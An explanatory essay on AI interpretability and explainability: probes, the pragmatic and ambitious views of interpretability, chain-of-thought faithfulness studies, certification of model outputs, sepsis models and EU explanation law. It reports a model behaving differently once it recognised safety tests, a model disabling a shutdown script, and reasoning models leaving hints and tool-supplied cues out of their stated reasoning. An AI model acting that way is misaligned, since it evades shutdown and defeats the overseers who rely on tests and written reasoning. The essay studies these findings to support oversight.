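Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result with probes that detect harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features worked well on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The features also helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, much as LIME had exposed the word "Posting". But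 Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect faults in datasets.

The DeepMind team reduced its work on autoencoders and, in late 2025, announced a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering and now recommends choosing a measurable task related to AI safety and trying the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda, who explained the change in a talk, told the interviewer Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

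The team's main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The intervention showed that the 0% was unreliable, but subtracting a direction can have side effects, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use.

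*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach selects methods that beat a baseline, whether or not they produce understanding. The DeepMind post answers that the task can be understanding itself. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who did not know it tried to discover it. A planted fault like this allows a fairer test than a readability score because the researchers who planted it know the right answer.

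### The case for full reverse engineering

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal of full understanding. It compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. It also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working. This matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

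The post's evidence is that circuits are getting simpler. A well-known 2022 circuit for the two-names task contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's newer networks, trained to have few connections, can do tasks of similar difficulty with circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons. But OpenAI built these networks from scratch to be easier to read, so this work is closer to building interpretable models than to explaining existing ones. According to the post, the techniques should extend to existing models.

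The post also proposes stricter tests, in which researchers would replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations and see whether the model still works. According to the post, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest of these tests. That leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it also means full understanding is still far away.

A commenter doubts that full understanding is possible. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure that could change the answer, and no one can hold that much detail in mind. If ambitious work aims only for more reliable partial answers, the commenter sees little difference between it and the pragmatic approach. Both sides support continuing some ambitious work, so they disagree mainly about how much effort it deserves.

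### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought is easy to read and can be very useful. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The DeepMind team read its chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This test confirmed their explanation, which they could not have done by reading the chain of thought alone.

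To measure faithfulness on a larger scale, researchers plant a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test had four steps:

1. Ask the question normally and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
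4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In an earlier experiment of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young found higher rates, but they depended heavily on the judging procedure. One procedure used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other accepted any matching keyword and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The table shows the percentage of cases that each procedure counted as faithful.

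| Model | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under one judge and first under the other. DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% is also hard to interpret, because Young used more explicit hints and the model may have changed.

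Acknowledgment also varied with the kind of hint. According to Claude Sonnet 4, models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that came from unauthorized access to the answers, but only 35.5% of hints about an answer they had supposedly given before. The second figure may be low partly because some switches happened by chance. Only 650 switches followed these hints, and reordering the options alone, to put the target first, produced 186. If a similar number of the 650 switches had nothing to do with the hint, then leaving it out of the reasoning was correct in more than a quarter of the cases.

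People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in 28.6%. Young describes the difference as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard and a more realistic setting. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, cues about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. Some cues were in the user's message, and others were in emails or notes retrieved by a tool. The researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention a preference without stating that it will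 follow that preference.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The drop from user message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. This is a problem for oversight of AI agents, which get much of their information through tools.

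The measurement may still include coincidental matches. The cues were split evenly between opposite sides, so a model that ignored the cue when taking sides would match it about half the time. Answers matched the cued side in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only questions on which the model had been uncommitted without a cue.

### Which faults carry over

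Researchers still do not agree on what they are trying to find. An autoencoder feature might be a compact description of activations, a unit that the network uses, or a means of changing the network's behaviour, and each calls for a different test. Reasoning might count as faithful if it mentions a hint, if it states a decision to follow the hint, or if the model produces its answer through the written steps. Young describes experiments that tested the last of these, in which researchers shortened the reasoning or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

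Explanations of language models also suffer from non-uniqueness and weak tests, though weak tests are easier to fix. Comparing every result with a random network and a simple baseline takes little work and would have exposed many of the misleading scores. Limiting the mapping to linear functions also helps. Neither measure would distinguish between two circuits that both pass, and testing more interventions will do so only if the circuits predict different results.

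The improvement is clearest for developers, who can change a suspected mechanism in the actual network and see whether the predicted behaviour follows. An applicant refused by a language model benefits little, because the lender must still check the model's written reason by running the model again.

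## Checking outputs instead of explaining models

Most users can't check an explanation of how a model works internally, so a hospital or lender could instead give them evidence that the model's outputs are usually right. Afroogh and colleagues propose this as a replacement for XAI. Experts would test a system and certify its performance, and users would rely on it much as patients rely on an approved drug.

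### Expert verification and the rest of the programme

Most of the programme concerns verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Other people benefit from this testing through professionals they already trust. A patient can't judge the pharmacology behind a prescription but trusts the doctor who wrote it, and that doctor could also vouch for an AI system's output.

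Three of the plan's eight steps concern building the system: experts give it continuous feedback, its interface adapts to their needs, and they help design the training data. The other five check the system through standard tests for each field, expert review panels, certificates that record performance under controlled conditions, audits of accuracy in different settings, and networks of experts who can challenge the outputs. For AI agents, which choose their own tools and steps, Afroogh and colleagues also want tamper-resistant logs and rules that software enforces while the agent runs.

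The plan combines two kinds of checking. An expert can verify every output before anyone uses it, but then a radiologist may have to read as many scans as before. Having a panel certify the system on a sample of cases takes less work, but nobody checks the output that a particular patient receives. Afroogh and colleagues say that verified outputs are as reliable as human recommendations. That is plausible if an expert checks every output, but it doesn't follow if a panel checks only a sample. They don't specify how accurate a system must be or when a certificate should expire. They acknowledge that experts may be biased, that reviews could delay useful systems, and that powerful interests could capture the panels.

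The programme's three smaller parts include "AI epistemology", which would determine when a model's output counts as scientific knowledge and set standards for replicating and testing it. Another part, "user-sensible AI", would replace universal explanations with guidance from a suitable professional, such as a child development specialist for systems that children use.

Under "model-centered interpretability", developers could continue to use LIME, SHAP, gradients and the study of internals to find faults, detect harmful requests and steer a model's behaviour. But nobody would present the results to users as the reasons for a decision or as facts about the world. Model-centered interpretability also includes interpretable models, so the programme gives up much less of XAI than the paper's title suggests.

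### Paracetamol and reliable processes

Clinical trials showed that paracetamol works, although nobody fully understands how. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that testing can similarly justify using an opaque model.

The reasoning is close to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. People are justified in believing what they see without knowing how the visual system works. Likewise, a doctor could be justified in believing a model's diagnosis if the model is usually right.

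In a standard objection, a person has reliable clairvoyant powers but no evidence of having them. Many philosophers think this person's beliefs are unjustified. Certification answers the objection by supplying the missing evidence.

Another objection, the generality problem, is harder to answer. Any single belief comes from many processes at once, which can differ in reliability. Suppose a skin-cancer model is right for 94% of all patients but only 75% of those with dark skin. For a dark-skinned patient, both figures describe the process that produced the diagnosis, and the theory doesn't determine which one matters.

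A panel could certify the model separately for each group, but this takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the error rate in a group is below 5%, the panel needs at least 59 cases from that group with no errors, because $0.95^{59}\approx 0.05$. Four age bands, two sexes, three skin types and ten hospitals make 240 groups, which would require more than 14,000 cases.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters defends the use of opaque models in science by pointing out that human experts are opaque too, much as Hatherley and colleagues do in defending explanations in medicine. A neuroradiologist can support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease with the plaques on the scan, her training and her record of accuracy.

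However, Peters explicitly denies that verified reliability is enough, and argues that developers must also work with scientists, monitor their models, and provide post-hoc explanations that are plausible and sufficiently faithful. In the example, the training and record resemble a certificate, while pointing to the plaques is an explanation a colleague can check. Peters's defence of opaque models therefore keeps the explanations that Afroogh and colleagues would withdraw from users.

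Paracetamol is also less of a black box than the comparison suggests. Researchers know how an overdose damages the liver, and this knowledge led to an antidote. Trials established that the drug works, but understanding part of the mechanism helps doctors when something goes wrong.

### When a good record stops being a guide

An old trial of paracetamol still describes the tablets on sale today because every tablet contains the same molecule. A developer can change a model at any time, so an old test may not describe the current version. Even for a single version, a good result at one hospital can be a poor guide to another. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave AUCs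 from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The second version did better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four American health systems. But a hospital would have learned little about the second version from a certificate for the first, and would have needed new tests to find out that the model had improved.

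A certificate can also become wrong even if the model doesn't change. Suppose an alarm goes off for 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. If 20% of patients have the disease, two out of three alarms are correct. If the hospital starts testing healthier patients, of whom only 5% have it, fewer than one in three alarms are correct. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) gives the example of a system trained on North American data and used in South Asia by someone unaware of the mismatch. Antibiotics have a similar problem, since they stop working as bacteria become resistant. Both cases call for continued monitoring, which the proposed audits could provide.

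Good test results can also depend on a shortcut. Afroogh and colleagues write that one sepsis model turned out to detect hospital workflow patterns instead of the disease. Judging by its title, the study they cite is about life-course analysis, so the example needs a better source. The danger is still real, because doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and antibiotics, and a model that receives these orders as input can score well by predicting sepsis when the doctor already suspects it. Afroogh and colleagues present the case as a failure of explanations, but such a model could also pass an accuracy test.

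Researchers can test for this shortcut without explaining the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examined only the predictions made before doctors acted. When the cut-off was the order for blood cultures and antibiotics, the AUC fell slightly under one definition of sepsis and did not fall under two others. When the cut-off was the first lactate test, the AUC fell to 0.75 under one of the latter two definitions, although another accuracy measure rose. In the study of four health systems, the second Epic model's correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors recognized the sepsis.

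These results are fairly reassuring about that shortcut, but researchers had to suspect it before they could test for it. Explanation tools can suggest what to test, so they should be part of certification.

Some outcomes arrive too late or never become known. A model that predicts whether someone will commit a crime within three years needs at least three years of follow-up. A lender sees whether approved applicants repay but never learns whether those it refused would have done so, so even a perfect repayment record would not show that the refusals were correct. The lender could approve a random sample of the applicants its model rejects, but this costs money, and a similar test is hardly possible when a mistake could kill someone.

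An accurate model may also fail to improve the decisions of the people who use it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) first compared a treatment model's recommendations with doctors' recorded decisions, and the recommendations were associated with better outcomes. In an experiment, 228 critical care physicians then made decisions about six complex written cases, and no form of AI advice significantly changed the quality of their decisions. Certifying the model from the records would have implied a benefit that did not appear in the experiment. The verification programme should therefore test doctors using the system, as well as the system's output.

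### Evidence for and against each option

Even a well-tested certificate gives a doctor little help with a difficult case. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes evaluative AI, a kind of support in which the user chooses an option to consider and the system shows evidence for and against it. The system doesn't have to recommend anything.

Miller compares two friends with good judgement. One always offers an opinion and defends it, while the other asks what you plan to do and points out the plan's strengths and weaknesses. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred the first friend. That shows what people find appealing in principle, but Miller also expects users to dislike the extra effort of the second approach.

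In Miller's example, a doctor must choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. The system narrows these to three, and the doctor asks about one of them, basal cell carcinoma. The lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and location on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two in the same way. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. The approach suits important decisions that someone has time to consider.

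Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using "weight of evidence". For an option $h$ and a feature value $x_i$, the weight is

$$\log\frac{P(x_i\mid h)}{P(x_i\mid \text{not } h)}.$$

Suppose 60% of expensive houses are well built, compared with 20% of other houses. Good construction has a weight of $\log 3 = 1.10$ in favour of "expensive". If 10% of expensive houses are old, compared with 40% of the others, old age has a weight of $\log 0.25 = -1.39$. For a well-built old house, the total is $-0.29$. If the two features are independent within each group, the house is somewhat less likely to be expensive than it was before they were considered, and the user can see that the case is close because the two weights nearly cancel.

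These weights are a form of feature attribution. They avoid the problem of suppressor variables, because a feature unrelated to the outcome is equally common in both groups and gets a weight of zero. But the underlying model treats features as independent within each price band, so it can count the same information twice if two features overlap.

In the experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and the third saw the evidence for all three price levels but no recommendation.

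| Measure | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance when the model was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Rejection of the model's correct answers | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Showing the evidence for all prices gave significantly better scores than either alternative and took no longer. However, someone who gave every answer 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, better than all three averages.

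The advantage also depends on how often the model is wrong. If everyone who avoided the model's mistakes chose the right price, people who saw all the evidence would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the recommendation. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, showing the recommendation would be better if the model was right more than about 76% of the time. A certified medical system should be well above that, although doctors may use evidence differently from the public.

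Evidence can mislead people as effectively as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and every participant chose it, but the true price was high. Afroogh and colleagues cite this research to support focusing on outputs instead of mechanisms, but the research fits that argument poorly because the most successful design hid the model's answer and showed how each feature counted.

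*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs, including one with no AI and one with evidence but no recommendation. The 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text. The researchers separately measured how well people detected the theme and how readily they said it was present (their bias). As the title suggests, similar performance can hide differences in bias. For example, doctors might distinguish sick from healthy patients equally well with two designs, but miss more cases with one and raise more false alarms with the other.

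Users can also check outputs without evidence from inside the model. Ehsan and Riedl describe a salesperson who sees that more than 65% of colleagues rejected an AI's suggested prices, and that one colleague sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. Colleagues' decisions and reasons can reveal changes in the world that the model has missed, though colleagues may all make the same mistake. For language models, they suggest breaking a question into easier related ones whose answers the user can check. If the model answers these incorrectly, the user has reason to doubt its original answer.

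### What European law requires

None of this gives refused applicants the reasons for the decision. If a lender's model is right 95% of the time, an applicant still can't tell whether their refusal is one of the mistakes. They also can't correct an error in the data without knowing that it mattered. Afroogh and colleagues count helping people contest decisions among the aims of post-hoc explanation, but they say little about how their programme would do this without such explanations.

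The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in its non-binding introduction, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

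The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could meet this requirement by showing how far the result would have changed with different personal data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

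A list of SHAP values does not clearly meet this standard. It shows differences from a baseline, while the Court's suggestion is closer to a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model. An explanation from an unfaithful proxy would fail because it would not describe the procedure actually applied. A certificate of accuracy would also fail because it contains nothing about the customer's data.

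The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in credit scoring and hiring. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organizations using it to interpret its output and use it properly, and to provide instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and known risks. Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right can apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

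Courts have had little chance to interpret these two articles, so the table's entries for them are based on the wording.

| Duty | Post-hoc attribution | Account of the procedure | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Only if it is faithful and shows how the data affected the result | Yes, if it covers the person's own data and result | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | May help users interpret outputs | Helps, but must come with performance data | Covers much of the required performance data |
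| AI Act, Article 86 | May help identify the main elements, but doesn't describe the system's role | Yes, if it covers both the system's role and the individual decision | No |

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. The EU has since postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to keep its original date. But the EU also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

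Patients have weaker rights to an explanation under these laws. When a doctor makes a diagnosis with an AI system's help, the decision is usually not solely automated, so the GDPR's rule does not apply. The uses covered by Article 86 include emergency triage but not ordinary diagnosis. A hospital therefore has more legal freedom than a lender to rely on verified performance, and it can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right.
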